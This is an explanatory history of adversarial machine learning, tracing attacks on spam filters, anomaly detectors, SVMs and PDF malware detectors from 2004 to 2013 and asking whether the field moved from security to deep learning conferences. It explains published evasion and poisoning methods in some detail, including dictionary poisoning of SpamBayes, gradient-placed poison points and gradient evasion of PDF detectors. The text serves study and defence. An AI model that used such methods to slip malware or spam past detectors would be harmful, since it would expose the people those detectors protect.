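# How adversarial machine learning moved from security conferences to deep learning conferences after 2014

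## Attacks on learning systems and the conferences that publish them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. These systems include spam filters, malware detectors and the networks that recognise objects in photographs. An attacker can alter a running system's inputs or the data it learns from. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terminology from the US standards agency NIST, restrict the subject to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems, which excludes stealing the password to a mail server that runs a spam filter.

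In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace research on attacking learning systems to a 2004 paper by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and to work soon afterwards by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, on getting spam past a filter by changing a few words. In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too faint for a person to notice could make a deep network (a learned model with many layers) mislabel a photograph, and interest grew rapidly. Much of the work now appears at deep learning conferences. The usual story is that the subject moved there from computer security, though whether it did depends largely on what "moved" means.

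### A spam filter and two ways to attack it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter's classes are spam and "ham", or legitimate mail. A simple filter might give every word a numerical weight, add up the weights of the words in a message, and file the message as spam if the total is above zero. For example, the weights might be 2.0 for "refinance", 1.5 for "winner", −1.2 for "meeting" and −0.8 for "agenda". A message containing only "refinance" and "winner" would then score 3.5 and go to the spam folder.

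The filter learns its weights from a training set of messages that people have already sorted. Its error on a message is measured by the loss, which is near zero when the filter is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. A common choice is log(1 + e^(−s)) for a spam message with score s, and log(1 + e^s) for a legitimate one. The spam above, at 3.5, has a loss of about 0.03. Training repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss, which is found from the gradient. For each number that one could change, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall.

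The trainer uses this tool to find how the loss depends on the weights for fixed messages, but an attacker can use it to find how the loss depends on the message for fixed weights. The calculation is easy for this filter because each word's effect is proportional to its weight. The spammer adds "meeting" and "agenda", which lowers the score from 3.5 to 1.5. Misspelling "refinance" so that the filter doesn't recognise it lowers the score by another 2.0. The score is now −0.5, the loss has risen to about 0.97, and the message reaches the inbox.

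An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. According to Biggio and Roli, early attacks on spam filters worked roughly by changing as few words as possible, starting with those that had the largest weights, so that the advertisement stayed readable. The weights of a deep network don't show the importance of each pixel in the same way, but the calculation that trains the network also yields the gradient with respect to its input, so the method carries over to images.

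Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model fails or misbehaves. The same filter is vulnerable because mail filters retrain on new mail, perhaps weekly, and anyone can send mail. An attacker sends junk full of the words "meeting" and "agenda", which recipients correctly mark as spam. At the next retraining, the spam weights of those words go up, and the filter sends a real meeting invitation to the spam folder.

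In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, showed how an attacker could corrupt the training data of SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads that scores words by how often they appear in spam and in legitimate mail. The crudest attack used messages containing an English dictionary. Adding 101 of them to a training set of 10,000 messages, about 1%, made the filter misfile so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep it. The attack was larger than that percentage suggests, because dictionaries are long. At 2% of the messages, the attack mail contained about seven times as many words as all the original mail. One motive for such an attack is to make users give up on the filter, so that they see every advertisement. The paper also describes a company bidding for a contract that sends the customer spam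 full of its rivals' names, so that the customer never sees the competing bids.

Poisoning attacks are usually harder to compute. The attacker is looking for the training data that will do the most damage to the trained model, so checking each candidate requires training the model again. One variant, the backdoor, matters a great deal later on. A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears in the input.

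### Terms for the attacker, and terms for the input

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and limits. A spammer, for example, wants to reach the inbox and can write any text in the body of a message, but may know little about the filter. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the model, and black-box if the attacker knows next to nothing and can at most send inputs and watch the results.

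Attacker cost is the money, time, skill, or model queries an attack requires, or the usefulness the input loses. For example, a spam email that misspells "refinance" gets past the filter but loses some customers.

Realizability means that a change computed in a model's feature numbers can be made to a real file, message or object that still does its job. A malware detector works on a list of numbers extracted from a program, and an attacker who follows the gradient may end up with a list that no working program could produce. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the list of numbers the feature space and the program itself the problem space. Most of the difficulty is in turning a change in the feature space into a change to the program. This problem hardly arises with digital images, because the pixels are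 the numbers and an attacker can change them directly.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change to an input that an experiment allows, as measured by a norm. For images, a common norm is the largest change to any single pixel. A system has worst-case robustness if its output is correct for every input within that budget, not just typical ones. Random testing is a poor way to establish this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. A search designed to find the failure is much more likely to succeed.

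A small ε is a stand-in for "the picture still shows the same thing" and does not measure the attacker's effort. Carlini and colleagues point out that in malware detection the size of the change may not matter, since the program only has to stay malicious while escaping the detector. A malware author can easily add a megabyte of dead code, whereas a spammer may find it hard to change even three words, because a customer has to read the text.

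### Three groups of venues

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where reviewers accept or reject complete papers, so reviewers' tastes influence what researchers write. Three groups of venues are relevant to adversarial machine learning.

The four main security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, ACM CCS, USENIX Security and NDSS. Jiang, Nagra and Ahammad (2016) chose the same four for *SoK*, their survey of machine learning in security, after consulting three published rankings and excluding two cryptography conferences. AISec, a workshop held with CCS, first met in 2008 and held its nineteenth edition in The Hague in November 2026. It still lists adversarial machine learning alongside spam, intrusion detection and malware among its topics.

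Pattern recognition and data mining form an older and looser group, made up of the journal *Pattern Recognition*, the data mining conference KDD, and ECML-PKDD, a European conference on machine learning and data mining. Newcomers tend to forget this group, although the 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues appeared at KDD rather than at a security conference. Jiang and colleagues added KDD to their four security conferences because of its early and steady record of publishing on machine learning for security. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on data in rows and columns, puts data mining under its own heading, separate from cybersecurity and AI.

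The main deep learning conferences are ICLR, NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) and ICML. They cover far more than deep learning, and NIPS and ICML are much older than the deep learning boom. NIPS had already hosted a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments for computer security in 2007, according to Biggio and Roli.

Conferences differ in what their reviewers ask for, though less than partisans on either side suggest. The 2027 USENIX Security Symposium requires every paper on the security of machine learning to describe its attackers and how practical the attack is. Work on robustness must have "a clear security flavour", and the organisers will reject papers that deal only with robustness to noise without review. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy tells theorists to make a convincing case that their results matter in practice. It also expects anyone who finds a flaw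 in a deployed system to tell the vendor, and reviewers can count a failure to do so against the paper.

NeurIPS asks its 2026 reviewers to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality. A theory paper needs no experiments there, and reviewers weigh its assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature. ICLR asks its reviewers four questions, chiefly whether the claims hold up and whether the paper adds new knowledge, and does not require a paper to beat the best existing method. Neither conference's criteria mention an attacker. A theorem about every image within ε of a given photograph can be published at NeurIPS without describing one, but at the IEEE Symposium its authors would have to explain who might exploit the failure and why. Data mining and pattern recognition reviewers tend to want a learning method that does well on several data sets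 compared with earlier methods, and to treat security as one application of it.

Two things weaken the contrast between security and machine learning conferences. NeurIPS has a separate category for papers inspired by a particular use, and their reviewers must check that the use case is real and comes from people outside the NeurIPS community, which is close to what a security reviewer would ask. Carlini and colleagues, four of the nine then at Google Brain, a machine learning laboratory, want a threat model even from researchers with no interest in security, because nobody can refute a claim of robustness that doesn't specify what it is robust to. The conference rules are also from 2026 and 2027, so they are weak evidence of what a reviewer wanted in 2014.

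### What "moved" can mean

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the works cited by 16 survey papers on AI security and privacy, and found 629 attack or defence papers from AI venues against 279 from security venues. The surveys all came out at security and privacy venues, so a bias toward AI conferences seems unlikely. But Zhang's AI category includes computer vision conferences as well as the three above, and a total over all years can't show whether papers moved from one field's venues to the other's. The security share could also have fallen without anybody leaving, if security conferences publish more of this work than they did in 2013 and deep learning conferences publish vastly more. A tally of "machine learning security" papers would miss some attacks, because USENIX tells authors to file an attack on a machine-learning phishing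 detector under web security.

The papers at deep learning conferences might come from security researchers who started sending their work to ICLR, or from a new and larger population, trained in deep learning, that took up the problem without reading the earlier work. Biggio and Roli favour the second explanation. They complain that newer papers date the field from 2014 and rediscover results already in the older literature. Some of the overlooked results are their own, so they are not neutral, but readers can check the claim against names and citations. Some people clearly belong to both groups, such as Nicolas Papernot, who co-wrote the 2019 guide with Carlini and is a programme chair of the 2027 IEEE Symposium.

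The last meaning concerns the problem and its definitions. These could change even if the venues and authors stayed the same, for example if a security conference began accepting malware papers that measure success by ε and never build a working program. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning over about six years. Roughly 40 dealt with malware, and many of those worked only in feature space.

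Each of the three meanings needs its own test. Counts of papers by venue and year help test the first, and authors' publication records help test the second. Testing the third requires reading each paper to see what the attacker is allowed to do and whether there is an attacker at all. Of the three common reasons Carlini and colleagues give for studying robustness, only stopping a real adversary requires someone who wants the model to fail. The other two are finding out how a system behaves in the worst case and measuring how far machines still are from human abilities.

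## 2004–2012: spam filters, attacker cost and poisoned training data

Early work on attacking learning systems nearly always assumed an attacker with a motive, usually a spammer, and much of the theory concerned the attacker's limited resources. Researchers attacked linear spam filters, worm detectors and, towards the end of the period, support vector machines, but rarely neural networks. They also published in a wide mix of venues, which matters for any claim that the subject later moved out of computer security.

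### The spammer's budget

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a spammer and the owner of a filter. The owner gains a little from each message sorted correctly and loses from each mistake. The owner may also pay to measure a feature, which costs almost nothing in e-mail but a lot in counter-terrorism, where establishing one fact can take staff and equipment. The spammer gains when spam reaches an inbox but incurs a cost for each change to the message. This limits how much the spammer will change, since an advertisement disguised too heavily no longer sells the product.

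The spammer's best move is the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message past the filter, provided those changes cost less than a delivered message is worth. Suppose the earlier linear filter has a fifth word, "Thursday", with a weight of −1.6. The spam containing "refinance" and "winner" still scores 3.5, so the changes have to take off at least that much. Suppose also that misspelling the product's name loses many customers, misspelling "winner" loses a few, and adding an unrelated word does little harm.

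| Change | Points taken off | Cost to the spammer | Points per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspell "refinance" | 2.0 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Misspell "winner" | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Add "Thursday" | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Add "meeting" | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Add "agenda" | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

A spammer who started with the words that have the largest weights would misspell "refinance" and add "Thursday", which brings the score to −0.1 at a cost of 6. Adding "Thursday", "meeting" and "agenda" also brings the score to −0.1, but at a cost of 3 and without changing the advertisement. No other successful attack has a cost this low, because two added words take off at most 2.8 points, and a misspelt "winner" plus one added word takes off at most 3.1. The attack is worthwhile if a delivered message is worth 20 units, but not if it is worth 2.

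With five words, an attacker can check every combination, but with thousands, finding the optimal attack is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the weights to a grid so that dynamic programming, a standard technique, could quickly find a nearly optimal attack.

They then let the filter's owner respond. Their naive Bayes filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the words as independent. A message's score is in effect the logarithm of the odds that it is spam. An owner who knows how the spammer chooses which words to change can work out which original messages would have been turned into the one that just arrived. Suppose each of the three padding words occurs in one spam in ten. Before the attack, only one in a thousand "refinance, winner" spams would have contained all three by chance.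 After it, they all do, because the easiest way to get any such spam past the filter is to add whichever of the three words it lacks. The padded message is therefore a thousand times as common among spam as the filter would estimate from its training data. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the message's score rises from −0.1 to 6.8, and the filter catches it.

The experiments used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. A delivered spam was worth 20 units to the spammer and each added word subtracted one, so the spammer could add about 20 words before the attack stopped being worthwhile. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 spams before the attack and all 481 after it. A filter adjusted for the attack missed 93. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adjusted one missed 164.

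These results are good, but they depend on the spammer playing well. The adjusted filter assumes that every spammer pads, so it treats an unpadded message containing "refinance" and "winner" as legitimate and lets it through. This removes false alarms (in the run above, the ordinary filter blocked two legitimate messages and the adjusted one blocked none), but it also lets through unaltered spam. Dalvi and colleagues left opponents who play badly to future work, along with players who don't know each other's costs.

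The game didn't settle when both sides kept adapting, either. Once the filter treated spammers' padding words as suspicious, spammers dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, spammers went back to them, and the filter's average payoff swung between two values indefinitely. Dalvi and colleagues proved that a stable pair of strategies exists if every change either costs one unit or is impossible, but they left the question open for the general game.

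### Probing a filter by sending it mail

Spammers don't usually know a filter's weights. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could find out by sending messages to a test account and seeing which ones arrive. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it passes, and an ideal message, the one with the best sales pitch. The cost of any other message is a weighted sum of its differences from the ideal one. The attacker's goal is to find a message that passes at close to the minimum cost, which doesn't require reconstructing the filter. The number of queries must grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of features, a common standard for feasibility in computer science.

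Suppose first that features can take any value. The attacker changes the blocked message into the passing one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have nonzero weight. Starting from a message that only just passes, the attacker then changes each of the other features in turn and measures how far it must move to flip the verdict. The shorter the distance, the larger the weight. Once the attacker knows the weights, the lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. In the table above, that feature is "Thursday". Adding it about 2.2 times would be enough, at a cost of 2.2, but a real message can't contain a fraction of a word.

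Real words are either present or absent, which makes the problem much harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-hard. The attacker can still search for a low-cost message without knowing this, by treating a legitimate message as the ideal spam message with a very long list of changes. The attacker undoes the changes one by one, keeping each reversal if the message still passes, then looks for pairs of changes that a single other change could replace. When neither step helps, the message's cost is at most twice the minimum. The proof of this bound covers only the case where every word has the same cost, so it wouldn't apply to the five-word table.

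To test the method, Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of linear filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. The two methods set weights differently, and the maximum entropy filter ended up with more large ones. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the attacker could use only words from a list. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

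| Filter | Attacker's word list | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common words | 12 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 9,000 |

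These medians exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs that failed at the start because the attacker never found a word that changed the filter's classification. In the remaining runs, the message's attacker cost was typically within 17% of the minimum and never more than 50% above it.

The table also shows a trade-off between two kinds of attacker cost, changed words and queries. Against naive Bayes, a spammer using the short list of common words has to change 11 more words but sends about 236,000 fewer queries. Lowd and Meek's cost function counts only the words, though a mail provider would surely notice a quarter of a million messages arriving at one test account. A spammer could reuse the words found through those queries across a whole campaign, since a word that makes one advertisement look innocent will help the next one too. A filter that retrains every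 week might undo this benefit, a possibility Lowd and Meek raised but didn't test.

### The Berkeley taxonomy

By the middle of the decade, there were enough attacks to need classifying. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, classified them along three axes. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) presented the group's classification at greater length.

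- **Influence.** A *causative* attack changes the training data. An *exploratory* attack leaves the trained model alone and exploits the mistakes it already makes. Poisoning is causative, and evasion is exploratory.
- **Security violation.** An *integrity* attack gets something harmful past the system. An *availability* attack causes so many errors, usually by blocking legitimate inputs, that the system is no longer any use.
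- **Specificity.** A *targeted* attack concerns one message or a few, and an *indiscriminate* attack a broad class of them. The Berkeley group treated this as a matter of degree.

Each combination of influence and violation has a spam filter example, and most of these examples have both a targeted and an indiscriminate version.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Send harmless mail containing the words of a future advertisement, so that the retrained filter passes the advertisement | Send junk full of ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail |
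| **Exploratory** | Misspell or pad an advertisement until it passes | Send spam with the victim's address as the sender, so that bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

The attack in the top left cell is the least obvious. A filter that only checks which words a message contains can't distinguish "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" from "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", so an attacker can train it on the second, innocent message and send the first one later. The bottom right cell was almost empty. The Berkeley group suspected that an attacker who wants to shut a system down but can't touch its training has easier ways to do so than attacking the learning component.

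Each axis covers something that is easy to overlook in a laboratory. Influence concerns where the training data come from and who labels them, which matters a great deal for a model that learns from strangers' mail and hardly at all for one trained on a fixed collection of photographs. Security violation concerns which kind of mistake occurs and whom it hurts. Dalvi and colleagues had run their filter with the penalty for losing a legitimate message set at 10, 100 and 1,000 times the penalty for letting in a spam, a difference that a single figure for accuracy under attack can't express. Specificity concerns whether average accuracy is informative, because a company that makes one rival bid vanish from one inbox leaves the filter's overall accuracy almost unchanged. The backdoors of later years also left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

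Researchers kept the older terms more consistently than the distinctions behind them. Biggio and Roli complain that some later work on deep networks uses "targeted" for an attack that forces one particular wrong label, whatever the input. They keep the older meaning, classify the kind of error separately, and add privacy as a third kind of violation.

In the 2010 version, attacker and defender each have a cost for every possible outcome. None of the three axes measures the size of a change to the input, and the attacker's abilities depend on the application. Barreno and colleagues point out, for example, that an attack on an intrusion detector often has to be a program that still runs. They describe how Tan and colleagues rewrote attacks on two Unix programs in 2002 to do the same damage through sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system) that the detector classified as normal.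 That was two years before the spam game, so the usual starting date of 2004 depends somewhat on which attacks one counts.

### How much bad data an attacker needs

An attacker who poisons training data has to supply some of it, so the amount is a natural measure of the attacker's effort. Michael Kearns and Ming Li had already studied this problem in learning theory in 1993. As Barreno and colleagues report the result, a learner that must keep its error rate below *e* can in general tolerate malicious training examples only up to a share of *e*/(1 + *e*). For an error rate of 5%, that is about 4.8% of the data, and for 1% it is just under 1%. This limits what any learner can guarantee, but it doesn't predict how much damage a given attack will do to a given filter.

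The 2006 Berkeley paper calculated the effort needed to attack one simple anomaly detector. The detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its data, raises an alarm about anything outside, and periodically retrains on the points it has accepted as normal. An attacker who wants it to accept a particular point outside the sphere submits a point at the edge, on the side facing the target. The detector accepts this point, and retraining moves the average and the sphere slightly toward the target. The attacker then submits a point at the new edge and repeats the process. Submitting all the points at once moves the sphere only a limited distance, so the attacker gets further by spreading them over many rounds of retraining, although each accepted point also makes the average harder to move.

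If the detector starts with N points, moving the sphere by D times its radius takes at least N(e^D − 1) malicious points, where e here is the constant 2.718. For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, moving it a tenth of a radius takes at least about 105 points, one radius about 1,718 and two radii about 6,389. The result is a lower bound on the attacker's work, the kind of statement that cryptographers like. Barreno and colleagues chose this toy detector because they could analyse it exactly, and they assumed that the attacker supplies every new point. Ordinary traffic arriving at the same time would presumably increase the number of malicious points needed.

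Nelson and colleagues, many of them from the same group, studied a realistic attack on SpamBayes, a widely used filter, but had no such bound for it. Their attacker could write the body of a message but not choose its headers, and every attack message went into the training set correctly labelled as spam. They used a public collection of 92,189 messages built around the e-mail of the energy company Enron.

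A few dictionary messages did so much harm because of how SpamBayes scores words. Apart from a smoothing step, a word's score runs from 0 (seen only in legitimate mail) to 1 (seen only in spam). Take a training set of 5,000 messages of each kind. The word "meeting" might appear in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spams, which gives it a score of 0.09. After 101 attack messages containing the whole dictionary, its score is 0.23, which still indicates legitimate mail. The word "escrow" might appear in 5 legitimate messages and no spam, for a score of 0. After the attack, its score is 0.95. Since SpamBayes judges a message by the words whose scores are furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, rare words that used to make a message look legitimate now make it look like spam.

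Attack emails containing the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups did more damage than emails containing an English dictionary, because the Usenet list included the slang and misspellings that people use. When these emails made up 1% of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

Nelson and colleagues also argued that knowing about the victim's mail lets an attacker send a shorter attack message that is harder to notice. Raising one word's spam score doesn't affect any other word's score, and it never makes a message look less like spam. The best attack message therefore contains every word that the victim's future mail might contain. An attacker who knows nothing about that mail has to send every word in the language, but one who knows about a particular message, such as a competitor's bid, can send just the words likely to be in it.

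They tested the short version of the attack on 20 target messages, with an inbox of 5,000 and 300 attack messages. When the attacker guessed only 30% of a target's words, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets, but the attack clearly doesn't require knowing the whole message.

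One of their two defences worked well against the crude dictionary attack. Before accepting a message for training, the defender trains a small filter on 20 messages with and without the suspect one, and counts how many more of 50 other messages are misclassified when it is included. On average, each dictionary message caused at least 6.8 more legitimate messages to be misfiled, while no ordinary spam caused more than 4.4. A simple cut-off between the two caught every dictionary message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spams. This defence did not work against the attack on a single target, because that attack harms a message that hasn't arrived yet. The other defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to the poisoned scores. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but almost all the spam ended up in the "unsure" category.

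### Placing a poison point by gradient

A dictionary attack takes no calculation, but *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how to compute where a single bad training point would do the most damage.

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, while tolerating some violations. Only the training points on the edge of the margin, or on the wrong side of that edge, determine the boundary, so deleting all the others would not move it. An attacker therefore wants to add a point that helps determine the boundary. The attacker gives the new point, x_c, a wrong label and looks for the position that maximizes the retrained SVM's hinge loss on a separate set of validation examples. This loss is the sum over validation examples of max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the true class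 (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the SVM's score.

An image with 784 pixels has far too many possible positions to retrain the SVM for each. Biggio and colleagues avoided this by using what is known about a trained SVM. Its score has the form

f(x) = Σ_j α_j y_j K(x_j, x) + b,

where K measures the similarity of two points, b is a constant, and α_j is the pull of training point j, which is zero for the points that don't count. Every point i exactly on the edge of the margin satisfies y_i·f(x_i) = 1. If x_c moves by a tiny amount, the retrained SVM has to satisfy the same equation for the same points. Writing Q_ij for y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j), the small changes must obey

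Σ_j Q_ij dα_j + α_c dQ_ic + y_i db = 0 for each point i on the edge, and Σ_j y_j dα_j = 0.

These equations are linear, and there are as many of them as unknowns, so solving them shows how the whole SVM responds to a small movement of x_c without retraining. Substituting this response into the hinge loss gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the position of the poison point. The attacker copies a real example, flips its label, moves it a short fixed distance in the direction of the gradient, and updates the SVM, repeating the last two steps until the loss stops rising. Each move must be short because the equations hold only while no point joins or leaves the edge of the margin.

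The experiments used pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0). Each SVM learned from 100 images, and the attacker used another 500 to compute the gradient. In the runs the paper shows, a single poison image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The lower figures already include the effect of the mislabelled image the attack starts with, so the rise comes from the gradient steps. The 7 that the attacker had labelled as a 1 gradually lost its bend and came to look like a 1. When Biggio and colleagues added more poison images and averaged over many random training sets, the error rose steadily with the share of poisoned data, though it varied a lot from run to run. One image in a hundred is the same share as in the SpamBayes attack, but an SVM limits the influence of any one point, so a single image would matter much less in a training set of realistic size.

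The attacker in this experiment is also much stronger than the one who attacked SpamBayes. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the training data and chooses the poison point's label, though they acknowledged that a spam filter's users wouldn't label messages the way the attacker wants. They also left open how to turn a computed point back into a real object, which is trivial for a digit but not for an e-mail. By 2012, two years before the well-known results on deep networks, researchers with a background in security had published a gradient-based attack at ICML that used images and didn't involve anyone who would profit from the error. They kept the taxonomy's careful account of what the attacker knows and controls but left out the spammer's budget.

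### Where the early work appeared

None of the six papers this account relies on most appeared at one of the four main security conferences. The spam game and the query attack were published at KDD. The first version of the taxonomy appeared at the security conference ASIACCS, and the full version in the journal *Machine Learning*. Nelson and colleagues presented the SpamBayes attack at LEET, a USENIX workshop, and the SVM attack appeared at ICML.

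That count slightly favours the machine learning side, because it follows the papers that later machine learning researchers tend to cite. The main security conferences also published attacks on learned detectors. At CCS in 2006, Prahlad Fogla and Wenke Lee analysed how to make malicious network traffic look statistically like normal traffic. Machine learning conferences had early work of their own. At ICML in 2006, Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis introduced an SVM that withstands the deletion of its most useful features, and at NIPS in 2009, Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer published a paper on game-theoretic equilibria for prediction.

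Chan and Lippmann (2006) edited a set of papers on machine learning for computer security for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, mostly about using learning to detect attacks, and mentioned workshops on the subject in 2003 and 2004. The 2007 NIPS workshop *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security* turned to attacks on the learning itself. Its organisers wanted to start a conversation between security and machine learning researchers and to draw the NIPS community's attention to security problems. The workshop led to a 2010 special issue of *Machine Learning*, which carried the full taxonomy. Questions in the call for papers included how much effort an adversary needs to evade a system, and what trade-offs there might be between accuracy and robustness.

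The security community had the AISec workshop from 2008. Ling Huang, Anthony Joseph and colleagues expanded an invited talk from the 2010 edition into *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper that defined the emerging field as the study of learning techniques that are effective against an opponent. The bibliography site researchr lists a paper by Nelson, Biggio and Laskov on the risks of learning in adversarial environments in the 2011 programme. The same three people published the SVM attack at ICML the following year, so at least this group published in both communities.

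In September 2012 many of them met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science workshops. The workshop page, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012), lists 29 participants, including Lowd, Biggio, Nelson, Laskov and Roli. Participants repeatedly discussed security practitioners' unease about relying on machine learning, and asked for learning methods that people could inspect and trust. They also wanted a proper definition of a secure learning algorithm and benchmarks to measure security. The workshop's keywords included game theory and learning theory but not neural networks. Afterwards, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security (Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop 12371)*, by Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, listed some fields outside computer security where the same problems might arise, including computer vision, mainly because of biometrics.

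## 2013–2015: the same gradient attack found twice

In 2013, two groups of researchers independently used the gradient of a trained model to find inputs that it would misclassify. One group wanted to know whether criminals could get malware past a detector, while the other was trying to understand what image-recognition networks had learned. The malware researchers published first, but the image-recognition paper made the problem famous.

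### A detector that seemed to resist evasion

PDF files can contain scripts that run when somebody opens them, so criminals often use them to spread malware. Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, described a detector that ignores the scripts and checks which paths are present in the tree of objects that makes up a PDF. For example, /OpenAction/JS points to a script that runs on opening and suggests malware, while /Pages/Count suggests a legitimate file. The detector represents each file as 6,087 yes-or-no features, one for each common path.

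They presented the detector at the security conference NDSS. Their 658,763 files came from Google searches and from VirusTotal, a site that runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus programs. In one test, their best model, an SVM with an RBF kernel, missed 44 of 38,207 malicious files and wrongly flagged 10 of about 90,000 legitimate ones. The kernel measures the similarity of two files as exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which shrinks towards zero as the files differ more. The boundary of such a model can curve, and no feature has a fixed weight.

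Šrndić and Laskov then attacked their own models. They assumed that the attacker knew the model completely but could only add content, since removing parts of a malicious file might break it. A decision tree, which sorts files by a series of simple tests, misclassified a real malicious PDF after they added one feature to it, and they advised against using decision trees for security. To attack the SVMs, they used mimicry, copying all the features of the legitimate file that the model classified most confidently into the feature lists of 5,000 malicious files. This cut a linear SVM's accuracy to about 50%. The RBF model missed 28 of the 5,000 files before the attack and 30 afterwards. The paper reports a success rate of 0.025%, although two files in 5,000 is 0.04%.

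They had no rigorous explanation for this, but guessed that the kernel's nonlinear transformation is hard to invert, so the attacker can't tell which changes matter. They also suspected a general conflict between a model's interpretability and its resistance to evasion.

### Following the gradient of the detector's score

Biggio and Roli recall reading this result and wondering what would happen if the attacker designed the attack for a nonlinear model. The attacker doesn't need to invert anything, because the gradient of the model's score shows which changes lower it fastest. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, turned this idea into a general attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), which appeared at the machine learning conference ECML-PKDD.

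The model gives each input a score g(x), which is positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d measures how much the attacker has changed and d_max is the most that the attacker can change. Biggio and colleagues wanted d to reflect the attacker's effort or the cost of the changes, as in the spam work. The attack takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score, moves back to the edge of the permitted region if the step went too far, and repeats until the score stops falling.

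Their PDF experiment used a different detector from the one at NDSS. Its features were counts of about 100 keywords, and d was the number of keywords added. Adding keywords is easy because the PDF format lets anyone append a new version to a file, but removing them can corrupt the file, so the attack could only raise the counts. The detectors learned from 500 files, with a threshold that let through 99.5% of legitimate files. Five to ten added keywords were nearly always enough to evade a linear SVM. Because its gradient is the same everywhere, the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized. The RBF SVM took more added keywords to evade, but the attack succeeded against it too.

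Neural networks were harder to attack at first because their gradients could be close to zero. The network's output is g = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), where h is its internal score, and the gradient of g contains the factor g(1 − g). If the network gives a file a 99.9% probability of being malicious, this factor is about 0.001, so a step barely changes the output and the search stops. Biggio and colleagues got around this by adding a second term to the objective that rewards moving towards regions where known legitimate files are common. This made the attack much more effective against neural networks and some RBF SVMs, but slightly less effective against linear SVMs, because the attacker took a less direct route.

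In the same paper, Biggio and colleagues also attacked a linear SVM trained on 100 images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. They changed a 3 until the SVM classified it as a 7, limiting the total change to 5,000 grey levels, equivalent to turning about 20 of the image's 784 pixels from black to white. The altered 3 hardly looked like a 7 unless they included the second term, which made it look like a mixture of the two digits.

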